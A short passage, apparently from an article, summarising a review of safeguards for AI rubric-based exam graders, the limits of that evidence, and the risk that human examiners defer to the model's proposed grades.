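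Each safeguard has some support from law or earlier research, but nobody has tested all seven together. Nagl is also the review's only author, and the evidence he reviews includes several of his own studies. He considers rubric-based graders ready for feedback on practice exams and for benchmarks, and thinks they can assist an examiner when marks count. He found no study that validates them for awarding marks without an examiner.

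Human reviewers may also catch fewer errors than a school expects. People who mark an essay after seeing someone else's grade tend to move towards it, so Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before looking at the model's proposal. No one has yet tested whether examiners would notice a confident but wrong proposal. A school could test this by adding some deliberately wrong grades, each with genuine quotations, to the proposals its teachers review, and counting how many they correct before any mark reaches a student.
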